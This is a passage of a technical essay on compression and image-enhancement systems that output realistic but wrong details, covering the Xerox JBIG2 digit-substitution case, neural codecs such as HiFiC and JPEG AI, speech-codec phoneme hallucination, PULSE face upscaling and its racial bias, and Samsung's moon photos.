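JBIG2 also has a mode, called soft pattern matching, that takes advantage of repeated symbols without this risk. The encoder still looks for a similar symbol in the dictionary, but uses it only to predict the new symbol's pixels. It then records the actual pixels, which takes few bits where the prediction is right. If the encoder matches a 6 to a stored 8, the file is larger than it would be with a good match, but the decoder still restores the 6 exactly. Howard (1997), in *Text Image Compression Using Soft Pattern Matching*, reports lossless compression about 20% better than that of JBIG, the older standard.

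The result is exact only if the encoder keeps every difference. Ye and Cosman also tested a lossy version that erases small differences before saving, unless that would change the number of holes or separate parts in a symbol. They compared it with plain substitution on 12 scanned pages. The last column of the table converts their error rates to a page of 2,000 characters.

| Method | Average file size | Substituted characters | Errors per 2,000 characters |
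|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, 20% threshold | 10,105 bytes | about 3% | 60 |
| Substitution, 20% threshold, with shape checks | 13,434 bytes | 0.25% | 5 |
| Substitution, 10% threshold | 16,687 bytes | 0.12% | 2.4 |
| Lossy soft matching, with shape checks | 13,024 bytes | 0.04% | 0.8 |

The shape checks include counting holes, which separates a "b" from an "h". This would also separate a clean 6, which has one hole, from an 8, which has two, but in tiny type a little stray ink can close the gap in a 6 and create a second hole. Engineers had measured this kind of error ten years before the Xerox case and published ways to reduce it with little extra computation. At the setting shown, soft matching produced smaller files and fewer errors than the 10% threshold, but encoding took five times as long.

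### How Xerox's explanation changed

Kriesel told Xerox about the errors on 25 July 2013, the day after their discovery. Over the next week, neither telephone support nor visiting technicians could explain them, though the technicians reproduced the errors on their own machines. According to Kriesel, in *Xerox scanning errors reproduced*, Xerox Germany at first thought he was joking. He published his findings on 1 August.

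On 6 August, a reader found a small notice about character substitution in his machine's settings. The same day, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin and imaging architect Francis Tse telephoned Kriesel, who recorded their account in *Conference call with Xerox*. They told him that the machines had three compression levels and that only the lowest, "normal", used JBIG2. They said Xerox had deliberately traded data integrity for smaller files at that level, which was not the factory default, and that the manuals mentioned the risk. By their account, the machine had worked as designed and someone at the company using it had chosen the wrong setting. Kriesel objected that few people would expect danger from a setting called "normal", and Xerox agreed that the names might mislead. Nobody on the call could explain why Xerox's support staff didn't know about the problem.

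Xerox's *Update on Scanning Issue* (2013) assured customers that they would see no substitutions at the factory default settings, which were the middle compression level, "higher", and a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch. On 9 August, Kriesel reported false numbers at "higher" and 300 dots per inch, after Xerox had confirmed the result on its own machine. Two days later, in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, he reported wrong digits at the "highest" level too. His three test files, one per compression level, all contained wrong digits. They measured 21, 34 and 67 KB, which showed that the setting did change the compression.

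Xerox then reversed its position. In an 11 August statement reported by Businessweek, it admitted that errors could occur at the factory settings and even at the highest settings, and it blamed a software bug. Kriesel writes in *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* that Dastin and Tse confirmed this by telephone. He dates the bug to about eight years earlier.

These statements suggest that substitution at "normal" was a design decision and that the bug spread it to levels where it shouldn't have occurred. Kriesel couldn't inspect the source code, but he infers from the results that the encoder left out the step that stores the differences.

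Xerox still called substitution "unlikely" for normal office documents and associated it with "stress documents", meaning pages with small fonts, stray pixels, poor legibility or repeated scanning. Kriesel replied that it also happened to characters that were small but perfectly readable. Xerox gave no error rate, so customers could not check whether substitution was unlikely. The exception for small fonts mattered because plans and cost tables often use small type, and a single wrong digit in them can be expensive.

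On 19 August, Kriesel tested the patch and found that it removed pattern matching completely. Xerox released the first patches on 22 August, and Dastin announced a second wave for the following week. Because Xerox sold through many separate dealers and had no central customer list, nobody knew how many machines remained unpatched.

### Why the theorem is only an analogy

Blau and Michaeli's theorem doesn't explain these errors. It applies when the input leaves the original uncertain, and it forces a loss of accuracy only near the best achievable performance. The scanner's encoder had the whole scan in memory, and an exact copy would have been perfectly accurate and realistic. A tight limit on file size can make some loss unavoidable, but Ye and Cosman's figures show that plain substitution made more errors than its file size required, since soft matching could produce smaller files with fewer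 errors.

The output looked realistic because a decoder that rebuilds text by substitution can only paste pictures that the encoder cut from the page itself and stored in the dictionary. A false 8 therefore has the right typeface, size and print quality. The posterior mean would turn the smudged digit from the earlier example into a blend of 6 and 8, but the dictionary contains no such blend, so the decoder's mistakes look like correct text.

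Of the three rules for choosing an output, the most probable estimate is the closest to what the scanners did. Both give one crisp answer for a whole group of similar inputs, so rarer shapes disappear. But an encoder that only counts differing pixels doesn't calculate which original is most likely. Suppose it puts seven 6s and three 8s in one group. The most probable estimate would print all ten as 6s and get three wrong, while an encoder that keeps the first symbol in the group might print all ten as 8s and get seven wrong. One of Ye and Cosman's designs reduces this risk by keeping the symbol that differs least, on average, from the rest of its group.

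Each pass over the paper gives slightly different pixels, which is enough to move a pair of symbols across the threshold. The 7556 therefore probably wasn't drawing at random, even though its changing errors look more like posterior sampling.

The encoder could have avoided the error when the 6 was legible, because the scan it had fits a printed 6 far better than a printed 8. The decoder couldn't correct the mistake, because pages with a 6 or an 8 in that position can produce exactly the same file.

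### Why the file can't reveal its own errors

For the same reason, nobody can undo the substitution. The file contains a position and a dictionary number, but the original pixels needed to check the match are gone. An inspector can find every place where the encoder reused a picture, but correct and incorrect reuse look identical. In the 6 August call, Kriesel told Xerox that if he called a JBIG2 document incorrect, nobody could prove him wrong. According to Kriesel's notes, Tse agreed and described it as a matter of probability.

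Other information sometimes reveals a wrong digit. The false 85 broke the order of the costs, and the wrong area did not match the sizes of the rooms. An account number usually has no such context, so readers can check it only against the paper or an independent scan of it. The 2013 software patch did not fix existing files. Kriesel concluded that scans with reused image patches have no legal value, whether or not an error occurred, though he calls his own legal assessment amateurish. After the call, he also proposed on his blog that if the machines kept the method, they should watermark every file made with it, so that later readers would at least know of the risk.

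### The German rule on replacement scanning

The problem is most serious when an office destroys the paper after scanning it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a technical guideline for this practice, which is called replacement scanning. Johnson (2015) reports in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* that the BSI prohibited both pattern matching with substitution and soft pattern matching from 16 March 2015. Kriesel describes this as a ban on JBIG2 in archives, but the version of the guideline published by the BSI (2017) doesn't cover long-term archiving. It forbids "symbol coding", the general technique of reusing stored symbols, in any format, but doesn't ban the JBIG2 format as such. The BSI has since revised the guideline, most recently in December 2024.

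The guideline is only a recommendation unless a law makes it binding, and one law comes close to doing so for federal authorities. *Verfahren des Scannens in der elektronischen Aktenführung* (2024), a guide from the German Federal Archives, explains that these authorities may replace paper documents with scans if the scans match the originals in image and content and the scanning process follows the state of the art. The law's explanatory notes allow the guideline to count as the state of the art.

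Soft matching can restore a page exactly, so forbidding it may seem excessive. The BSI argues that even a correct implementation can't give legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the paper. The lossy version that Ye and Cosman tested supports this concern, since it alters some pixels before storing the differences. But a scanner could also alter a page before saving it in any other lossless format, and the BSI accepts both lossless and ordinary lossy compression. The distinction makes more sense if it is based on the kind of damage, since symbol coding can leave a wrong character that looks perfect, while damage from ordinary lossy compression tends to be visible.

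Inspection is a weak substitute for such a ban. The guideline requires a quality check before anyone destroys the paper, but for large volumes of documents with normal protection needs, it allows staff to check only samples. Staff can spot a missing or illegible page at a glance, but to catch a false 8 they would have to compare the digits with the paper one by one.

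## Neural image compression that changes details

A neural codec, which compresses and rebuilds images with neural networks, can draw shapes that were not in the original, whereas the faulty scanners could only paste in shapes that occurred somewhere on the page. In one test, the codec HiFiC changed the printed number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664, with no blur to reveal the change.

### How a learned codec works

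To compress a photograph, JPEG first describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a preset factor and rounds the result, which discards information. Finally, it stores the rounded values without further loss using entropy coding, which gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. The decoder adds the wave patterns back together, so missing information appears as blur or visible blocks.

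A learned codec follows the same steps but replaces most of the fixed rules with neural networks. One network converts the image into a grid of numbers called the latent, and the codec rounds these numbers. Another network estimates how probable each rounded value is, so the codec can use fewer bits for likely values. The file also includes a small summary of the latent, because reading the compressed values requires the same probabilities. A final network, the decoder, turns the rounded latent into an image.

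Training balances file size against distortion. The networks minimize λ·r(y) + d(x, x′), where x is the original, x′ is the output, y is the rounded latent, r(y) is the number of bits it takes up, d is the distortion and λ sets the price of a bit. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, built HiFiC by adding a term for realism:

λ·r(y) + d(x, x′) − β·log D(x′, y)

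D(x′, y) is a critic's estimate of the probability that the picture is genuine. The term shrinks as this probability rises, and β sets its weight. The critic receives the latent as well as the picture. Otherwise, the decoder could reduce the term by producing a natural image unrelated to the input, and only the distortion penalty would discourage this. When Mentzer and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1.5, realism improved and distortion got worse, though the effect was smaller for larger files.

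Newer codecs often use a diffusion model, guided by the latent, as the decoder. Some deliberately leave more to the model where the picture is complicated. *CADC* (Sheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates an uncertainty value m for each part of the latent and divides by it before rounding. Doubling m cuts the local ratio of signal power to rounding noise to a quarter, so the decoder relies more on its prior there. This suits grass or hair, where one plausible texture is as good as another. But the formula doesn't account for what the detail means, so it can treat small print the same way.

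### Realism with a limited number of bits

In restoration, the damage has already happened. In compression, the designer decides how many bits to keep, so the tradeoff between distortion and realism gains a third quantity. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, define the rate-distortion-perception function as

R(D, P) = min I(X, X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

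I(X, X̂) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much information the output contains about the original. R(D, P) is therefore the fewest bits that could keep distortion within D and the distance from genuine data within P. Blau and Michaeli prove that R(D, P) never rises when either limit is relaxed. They also prove, under a mild condition on the distortion measure, that perfect realism requires extra bits at some level of distortion.

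A biased coin shows how much distortion perfect realism can add. Suppose the coin lands heads 10% of the time, and a decoder must write heads or tails for every flip. Distortion is the share of flips it gets wrong. If the decoder receives no bits, it faces the same choice as with the smudged digit. It can write tails every time and be wrong for 10% of flips. Perfect realism requires it to write heads at random 10% of the time, which makes it wrong for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of flips.

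With some bits available, the minimum without a realism requirement is H(p) − H(D), where p is the probability of heads and H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the coin. With perfect realism, the formula is

R(D, 0) = 3H(p) − H₃(D/2, p) − H₃(D/2, 1 − p)

for D up to 2p(1 − p), where H₃(a, b) is the entropy of a three-way choice with probabilities a, b and 1 − a − b. For this coin, the two formulas give the following values.

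| Bits per flip | Lowest share of wrong flips | Lowest share with perfect realism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.469 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.183 | 5% | 6.3% |
| 0 | 10% | 18% |

Achieving perfect realism while holding the error at 5% would take 0.223 bits per flip, or 22% more. The penalty for realism is largest when the file is nearly empty and disappears when the file is large enough to be exact.

Blau and Michaeli apply the restoration theorem's limit to compression, where perfect realism at most doubles the lowest squared error possible at a given file size. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021) show in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* that perfect realism exactly doubles this error if the decoder has only the file and its own random numbers.

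Perfect realism doubles the lowest mean squared error possible at a given file size. Once the file is fixed, the original and the output vary independently, so the average squared distance between them is at least the variance of the originals that share a file plus the variance of the outputs that share it. The variance of the originals is at least D_min, the lowest error possible at that file size without the realism requirement. If realism is perfect, the outputs follow the same distribution as the originals, so the file is also a compressed description of the output, and the variance of the outputs is at least D_min too. The total is therefore at least 2·D_min. With an encoder that achieves D_min, the decoder reaches this bound by sampling from the posterior distribution of originals given the file.

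In the earlier bell-curve example, perfect realism added only 17% to the error. The noisy reading had unlimited precision, so it could determine the output exactly, with no spread. A short file can't do that. The coin example with no bits is consistent with the theorem. If the decoder could output a fraction, its best answer would be 0.1, with a squared error of 0.09, and perfect realism doubles that error to 0.18.

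### Randomness that encoder and decoder share

The formula that defines R(D, P) doesn't guarantee that any codec can achieve the rate it gives. In *A Coding Theorem for the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, Theis and Wagner (2021) proved that a codec can, provided that the encoder and decoder share random bits that take up no space in the file.

In their construction, the encoder and decoder use the shared bits to generate the same endless list of random candidate images. The encoder picks a candidate that suits the original and stores only its position in the list, and the decoder looks it up. For a single image, the overhead is at most log₂(R + 1) + 4 bits, where R is the theoretical minimum, or about 14 bits if R is 1,000. Sharing helps because the encoder can compute what the decoder's random numbers will produce and choose its message accordingly. A decoder with private random numbers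 adds detail that the encoder can't predict, which is why its error doubles.

In theory, strict realism requires the encoder and decoder to share many random bits, possibly more than there are in the compressed file, as Hamdi and Gündüz note. Yet practical codecs manage without this. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) traces the discrepancy to the definition of realism, which compares whole distributions, although people look at one picture at a time.

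Critics replace the comparison. A critic gives each output x a score δ(x) for how untypical it is, under the rule that Σ p(x)·2^δ(x) ≤ 1, where p(x) is the probability of x among genuine items. A genuine item therefore has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 10 or more. One critic measures the longest run of heads in a series of coin flips. In 1,000 flips of a fair coin, that run is usually about log₂ 1,000, or 10, flips long. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails has the right number of heads but fails the test because its longest run is one flip. Most sequences that people make up also fail because their runs are too short.

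Hamdi and colleagues require the average score to stay bounded for every critic that a computer could run. They prove that a codec can meet this requirement at the rate given by R(D, P) without shared randomness. The encoder and decoder keep one fixed list of candidates, drawn once from the distribution of genuine data, instead of generating a new list for each image. Each entry looks real on its own, and a critic would have to inspect an impractically large batch of outputs to detect that they all come from one list.

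The proof treats a signal as a series of independent symbols, which a photograph is not, so it applies to image codecs only by analogy. It still shows that realism offers little protection against changed details, because these critics receive only the outputs, not the originals. 2254-7664 is as typical a telephone number as 2264-7668, so even the most powerful critic would have no basis for rejecting it.

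### Miscompressions in 552 photographs

Hofer and Böhme looked for such changes by compressing photographs from three standard collections with five neural codecs. They inspected the results for 552 images by eye, using difference images where necessary. They call a change a miscompression if a person would describe that part of the picture differently in the original and the output.

In one study, the neural codec HiFiC compressed a photograph from a 4.1 MB lossless file to 159 kB and changed two digits of an eight-digit number in it. The number filled less than half a percent of the image. Google's text-recognition service read the same wrong digits that people did. JPEG at 158 kB left the number hard to read.

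The size limit didn't force this error, since eight digits take 27 bits to store and HiFiC's file had about 1.3 million. The training loss rewards closeness in pixels and network features, and it gives a digit's strokes no more weight than other strokes of the same size. The study didn't test whether the file still contained evidence for the right digits. One way to test this would be to edit the photograph to show 2254-7664, compress it and compare the two files. If they were identical, no decoder could have recovered the number.

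Hofer and Böhme sort miscompressions into three categories.

| Category | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights go out, a lit watch face goes dark, a cross vanishes from a church tower, people disappear from a park |
| Geometry | Position, angle or scale | A French flag looks like graffiti on the wall behind it, a face in profile points in a different direction, a leaf resembles a crack in the floor |
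| Shape | Contours | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6, arrow-shaped traffic lights become round |

A separate yes-or-no flag marks changes to symbols, in any category. The change to the leaf is not flagged and probably does no harm. The change to the traffic light is flagged because a round green light usually permits drivers to go in any direction and an arrow does not.

All five codecs produced miscompressions, so they can occur without a realism term in training. However, the two codecs with generative decoders, HiFiC and a diffusion codec called CDC, produced the most deceptive results. CDC was more likely to damage text visibly, which makes people less likely to trust the altered text. Photographs of one large object against a plain background were less susceptible, and most of the changes affected small details.

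HiFiC's decoder returns one picture per file, so decoding a file repeatedly can't reveal that a digit is uncertain. CDC uses random noise, and Hofer and Böhme still found miscompressions when they varied it. They don't say whether the wrong details changed from run to run. If those details stayed the same, repeated decoding wouldn't expose them.

The study shows that these errors exist but not how common they are, because it presents selected examples and gives no error count for the 552 images. It also doesn't show whether HiFiC changes more numbers than another codec at the same file size.

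### When almost no bits are left

At very small file sizes, a codec has to lose most of what was specific to the original. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested several generative codecs below their normal file sizes in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*. The pictures became less faithful to the originals, and well before the file size reached zero, objects also deformed, important things disappeared and the scenes stopped making sense. The researchers call this semantic collapse.

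The tradeoff between accuracy and realism doesn't explain incoherent output, since a decoder with no bits could still output a coherent photograph of something else. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training goals, after comparing the direction in which each goal pushes the decoder. Squared error and LPIPS, a distortion measure based on neural network features, pushed it in largely the same direction. Both directions were nearly at right angles to those of goals based on image content, and at lower bitrates they were more often opposed to them.

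Their own codec, RAE-CoD, works with the features of a network trained to represent image content. It can compress a 256-by-256-pixel picture to 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 messages. At about 0.008 bits per pixel, or 66 bytes per picture, its average error in content features was 25.7% lower than the best competitor's, and its output's distance from genuine images was 69.1% lower. By these measures, the competitors were therefore not near the frontier of the tradeoff between realism and faithfulness, and some of the damage they did to images was avoidable.

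An AI model that can interpret images scored the outputs out of 100. As the files shrank, recognizability stayed between 86.7 and 87.2 and content quality between 69.2 and 70.7, but consistency with the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2. At 16 bits, a different random start could change what an object was or where it stood, though about four extra bits made the meaning more stable.

In a user study, people preferred RAE-CoD to each of five alternatives at similar file sizes, with 64% to 91% of the votes. Its pictures are better by any ordinary standard, and at moderate sizes they also keep more of the original's content. At the smallest sizes, however, viewers can tell that something went wrong when a picture has collapsed, whereas RAE-CoD's pictures show no such sign even though their content is still mostly wrong. The decoder cannot avoid this error with so few bits, so the only remedy is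 a larger file.

### Speech codecs with clean but wrong sounds

Speech codecs fail in the same way. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (Yi and Kim, 2026) describes phoneme hallucination, in which a decoder produces a clear speech sound that differs from the one the speaker made. An older codec would have produced noise or a muffled sound instead. Phoneme hallucination can happen when the codec sends too few codes per second to represent each sound, or has too few different codes to choose from.

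The experiment compared several training goals for a speech codec, all at 187.5 bits per second and with recordings of one speaker as training data. One common goal is to preserve the features that a speech network extracts from the recording. A second is to match the decoded speech to the written text. A third uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the original recording and then measure how well the decoded speech supports the same words. The table gives the share of words that two recognisers got wrong in the decoded speech, along with PESQ, an automatic score for sound quality where higher is better.

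| Training goal | Word errors, Whisper | Word errors, wav2vec 2.0 | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve speech features | 3.33% | 11.2% | 1.42 |
| Match the written text | 2.34% | 7.13% | 1.39 |
| Support the same words | 1.45% | 4.56% | 1.35 |
| No compression | 0.95% | 1.74% | 4.64 |

Changing only the training goal cut the word errors by more than half, so many of them were avoidable at this bitrate. Yi and Kim also cite an estimate that speech communication needs only about 100 bits per second. The two recognisers give different counts of the remaining errors. Whisper may be correcting some wrong sounds from context, in which case its lower figures understate the problem.

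The sound-quality score, PESQ, ranks the three codecs in the reverse of their order for preserving words. Yi and Kim warn that PESQ is unreliable when the timing of the output shifts, but eleven audio experts who rated overall similarity to the original also gave the three codecs comparable scores. The difference appeared only when 18 English speakers compared the speech with a written transcript.

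### What the tests for JPEG AI measure

These techniques are now part of an international standard, JPEG AI. The JPEG committee published its first version in 2025 and calls it the first international image standard based on end-to-end learning. ISO's *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) gives its purpose as compressing images for both human and machine vision. The committee expects it to benefit fields from digital media to visual surveillance, and JPEG (2025) reports an experiment in running it on smartphones. Before the standard was published, Hofer and Böhme objected to the surveillance plans because they consider neural compression unready for uses where a false detail could lead to a wrongful conviction.

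A tutorial by JPEG (2025) lists viewer ratings, objective quality metrics and measures of complexity among the ways to assess the codec. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues, 2024) names seven of the metrics, including PSNR and several measures of structural similarity. All seven compare how two images look, but do not test whether a number or an object in the image has changed into a different one. According to Tsereh and colleagues, the standard's developers found that such metrics agree less well with human judgement for learned codecs than for conventional ones, and the metrics also respond weakly to damage in small areas.

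Tsereh and colleagues searched for that damage by compressing about 350,000 photographs with development versions of JPEG AI and with a conventional codec at a similar file size, then looking for regions where JPEG AI did worse. Crowd workers confirmed 46,440 cases, of which 26,963 involved text. Other cases resemble Hofer and Böhme's categories. For example, the lines of a car's grille changed direction, and red nail polish lost its colour.

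These figures don't give an error rate, because one photograph could contribute several cases, one vote out of three was enough to confirm a case, and the search ignored regions where both codecs failed. More importantly, the method is poorly suited to finding substitution errors. For text, the workers saw the two compressed versions without the original and chose the more distorted one. If JPEG AI had turned a 6 into a crisp 5, they would probably have judged its version the less distorted of the two. The collection therefore documents text that JPEG AI visibly damaged but may miss characters that it replaced with other legible ones.

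JPEG (2026) is also extending a separate standard, JPEG Trust, to include watermarks that can carry information about a picture's origin and integrity. A reader could learn from such a watermark that a neural codec had processed the file, but not which digit the codec had altered.

### The case for generative decoding

The argument for these codecs is that people prefer the results. Mentzer and colleagues asked 14 participants to compare nine compression methods on 20 photographs, which produced 4,876 comparisons. HiFiC at 0.237 bits per pixel beat BPG, a conventional codec, at 0.504. HiFiC's smallest setting, at 0.120 bits per pixel, did about as well as BPG at 0.390. The original stayed on the screen throughout, and participants had to choose the version that "looks closer to the original", so they were judging closeness as well as beauty. They preferred HiFiC even though its PSNR was comparatively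 poor.

This is good evidence about hair, fabric and foliage, but weak about symbols. Participants compared crops of 768 by 768 pixels. A detail of 64 by 64 pixels, the size of many of Hofer and Böhme's examples, covers 0.7% of such a crop and would rarely decide a vote. Mentzer and colleagues themselves found small text that looked as if it were in another script, and they warn against using HiFiC for medical images or important documents.

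People can follow that warning only if they know an image is important when they compress it. Hofer and Böhme give the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which a bystander's phone photo helped police identify a suspect. The relevant part made up 0.2% of the pixels, and the bystander couldn't have known it would matter. A warning in a research paper also isn't attached to the image file. Hofer and Böhme want each picture's metadata to record the use of neural compression, so that a journalist or investigator could find it.

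JPEG might not have preserved the evidence either. At the same file size, it made the telephone number hard to read, so an investigator might have had no number to follow. A larger file isn't always possible. Sheng and colleagues mention satellite messaging from phones, where a packet may hold only 450 bytes, and a plausible picture may be more useful there than a grey smear. An invisible loss is better than a visible one in a holiday photograph, but in evidence a missing number is better than a false one, because it leads to further inquiry while a false number can lead to the wrong person.

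Designers could reduce this conflict because the encoder still has the original image. Hofer and Böhme propose that the encoder decode its own file before saving it, look for differences in meaning, and use more bits where it finds them. Text recognition would have detected the changed telephone number. Other changes are harder to detect automatically. When Hofer and Böhme gave ChatGPT the two versions of the church tower, it mentioned a cross only in its description of the first, but it described the lit and the dark watch in the same way.

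A result by Yan and colleagues suggests a different safeguard. They prove that, for squared error, an encoder that is optimal with no realism requirement is also optimal when perfect realism is required, so only the decoder has to change. The same file could therefore come with two decoders, one that produces a realistic picture and one that produces the posterior mean. A family would open a photograph with the first, while an investigator could use the second, which would show a blur wherever the file doesn't contain enough information to determine a digit.

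## Photo enhancement that invents faces and textures

Unlike an encoder, a program that enlarges an old photo or one taken from a distance has no original to compare its output with, so any missing detail has to come from its prior. PULSE, a face enlarger from Duke University, showed in 2020 that the result may look very little like the person in the picture.

### Searching for a face that fits

Most earlier programs started with the small picture and added detail to it. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, searched among finished faces instead. They used StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a sharp face and that NVIDIA had trained on photographs from Flickr. The search works as follows:

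1. Pick a list of numbers at random and generate its face.
2. Shrink that face to the size of the input and measure how much the two differ.
3. Adjust the numbers in the direction that reduces the difference.
4. Repeat for 100 steps, and accept the face if the remaining difference is below a small threshold.

The search also keeps the list at a fixed distance from zero. StyleGAN was trained on random lists of 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and nearly all such lists lie about √512, or 22.6, from zero. Lists at other distances may not produce a realistic face because few of them appeared in training.

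PULSE can turn a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1024 by 1024. Each side grows 64 times, so every input pixel becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 output pixels. Suppose that shrinking a picture means averaging each block of 4,096. If an input pixel has a brightness of 100, the block could be an even 100, or half of it could be 60 and the other half 140, in any arrangement. The input therefore supplies 256 averages for each colour, while the output has 1,048,576 pixels to fill. Most of the pictures that satisfy those averages are meaningless noise, and StyleGAN excludes them, but many different faces remain. (PULSE's own shrinking method uses weighted averages, which leave just as much undetermined.)

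A face can therefore match its input perfectly and belong to someone else. Menon and colleagues produced visibly different people from the same input by starting the search at different random points. In documentation they added later, they describe the results as imaginary people and warn that PULSE can't identify or reconstruct the original. They also conclude that face recognition from blurry images is impossible, which goes too far. A few hundred coloured pixels can't single out one person from everyone alive, but they might rule out a bald man on a shortlist of three suspects.

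In a smaller test, each method enlarged faces from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels, and 40 people rated the realism of the results from 1 to 5. FSRNet is a network trained for pixel accuracy, and FSRGAN is a version of it with a critic.

| Method | Average rating | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement (smooth interpolation) | 1.34 | 23.40 |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 |
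| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 |
| Original photographs | 3.74 | – |

PULSE's ratings came close to those of real photographs, but its output was less accurate than simple interpolation. Under the theorem, perfect realism needs at most twice the lowest achievable squared error. PULSE's PSNR is 3.9 dB below FSRNet's, which corresponds to roughly 2.5 times the squared error. Some of PULSE's error was therefore avoidable and probably arose because its search accepts any realistic face that fits the input, however unlikely that face is.

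### The pixelated Obama photograph

In June 2020, someone uploaded a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to a public demonstration of PULSE, and it returned the face of a white man. Photographs of other people of colour produced similar results. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *New AI is amazing at depixelating images* includes an example with the actress Lucy Liu.

Researchers then argued about the cause. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. As The Gradient recounts, Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, objected that data are not the only source of bias, and LeCun replied that he had meant this particular case. In a Verge report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, called the developers' failure to test for this situation astounding negligence.

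Menon and colleagues responded by adding a section on bias to their paper. They first checked whether PULSE was failing to find matches for some groups. On a more balanced set of faces, it found matches for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and 90.2% of Latino people, a spread too small to explain the pattern. Changing the search radius and trying more starting points made no difference. They concluded that the main cause was probably StyleGAN, and cited an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

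By Bayes' rule, those proportions matter most when the input is least informative. If a pixelated face fitted white and Black people equally well, a posterior based on StyleGAN's output would make a white face about seven times as likely as a Black one. Pixel brightness is some evidence of skin colour, but pale skin in dim light can produce the same values as darker skin.

The investigation gives both sides some support. StyleGAN's skew may come from its training photographs, as LeCun said. But generative adversarial networks can also fail to reproduce parts of their training data, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the bias worse. Raji's point about testing is the best supported. Almost 90% of the celebrities in the standard test set, CelebA HQ, are white, so a method could score well on it while failing for most of the world's population.

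Better data would correct the proportions across many pictures, but the program still could not determine which of the matching faces was Obama's, because it would have to generate 4,096 pixels from each input pixel.

### Detail on a blurred moon

A similar dispute over phone cameras reached a much larger public in March 2023. A Reddit user called ibreakphotos shrank a sharp photograph of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it. According to BGR's *Samsung Accused Of Faking Galaxy S23 Ultra's Amazing Moon Photos*, he displayed the result on a monitor in a dark room and photographed it from across the room with a Samsung phone. The phone's photograph showed detail that the image on the monitor lacked.

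Samsung explains the processing on a support page updated in April 2024. Since the Galaxy S21, Scene Optimiser has been able to recognise the moon, though not when clouds obscure it. The camera then combines more than ten exposures into one image with less noise, and a neural network removes the remaining noise and enhances details. The camera also adjusts the brightness, so an evening sky can look darker in the photo than it was. Owners can turn Scene Optimiser off in the camera settings.

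Combining exposures adds real evidence because the noise changes between exposures while the moon stays the same. But it can't recover a crater that is missing from the image on the monitor. Sharpening can partly undo a mild blur, so it could explain some of the added contrast, but it can't restore detail lost when the image was shrunk. Fine detail in the Reddit user's result would have had to come from the neural network's training. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra accused of capturing fake moon photos* reports that the magazine Tom's Guide repeated the test and got different results, so the test is not conclusive.

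The moon is an unusually safe subject for enhancement that invents detail. It always turns nearly the same side towards Earth, so a network that has learned its craters will usually put them in the right places. The added detail may be accurate even though the camera did not record it. The same learned prior would be useless for a new crater, and it could cause the network to erase an aircraft passing in front of the moon.

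The support page also describes moon shots at 100 times zoom, where the sensor records very little detail and the network adds the most. Samsung explains the general method there and how to turn it off, but offers no way to tell from a finished photograph which details the sensor recorded. It ends the page by promising to reduce "any potential confusion" between shots of the real moon and shots of a picture of it. That would stop the Reddit user's trick from working but would not change how photographs of the real moon are processed.

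### Wrong words in enlarged photographs

Researchers can count such inventions in text, because a word is either right or wrong. *TGSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Samsung's Toronto laboratory, tested current enlargers on 847 pairs of real photographs, with one of each pair taken at low resolution and the other at high resolution. The researchers ran a text recogniser on the enlarged pictures and compared its output with the words in the high-resolution photographs.

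The reported precision is the share of readings that are correct, and recall is the share of real words that the recogniser read correctly. The table converts these into counts per 100 real words. MUSIQ is an automatic score of how good a picture looks, calculated without comparing it to the original, and higher is better. SUPIR and TeReDiff use diffusion models, and TeReDiff was designed specifically to restore text.

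| Method | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ | Right words | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 27.86 | 24.1 | 22 | 10 |
| Swin2SR (not generative) | 27.64 | 48.4 | 31 | 17 |
| SUPIR | 24.16 | 59.6 | 37 | 45 |
| TeReDiff | 24.98 | 62.4 | 42 | 37 |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 25.05 | 67.2 | 42 | 17 |

TeReDiff made 20 more words readable than plain enlargement did, but it also produced 27 more wrong words. More than half of the legible words in SUPIR's output were wrong.

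Hu and colleagues propose TGSR, which prevents the program from sharpening text it probably can't recover. At each step of the diffusion process, a small detector flags text likely to come out wrong. The program then pulls those areas towards the output of a conventional enlarger, which leaves them soft, and continues to sharpen everything else. This removed more than half of TeReDiff's wrong words and almost none of the right ones. When Hu and colleagues applied the same pull to all text, the number of right words fell from 42 to 38, so the gain depends on selecting the text that is likely to come out wrong.

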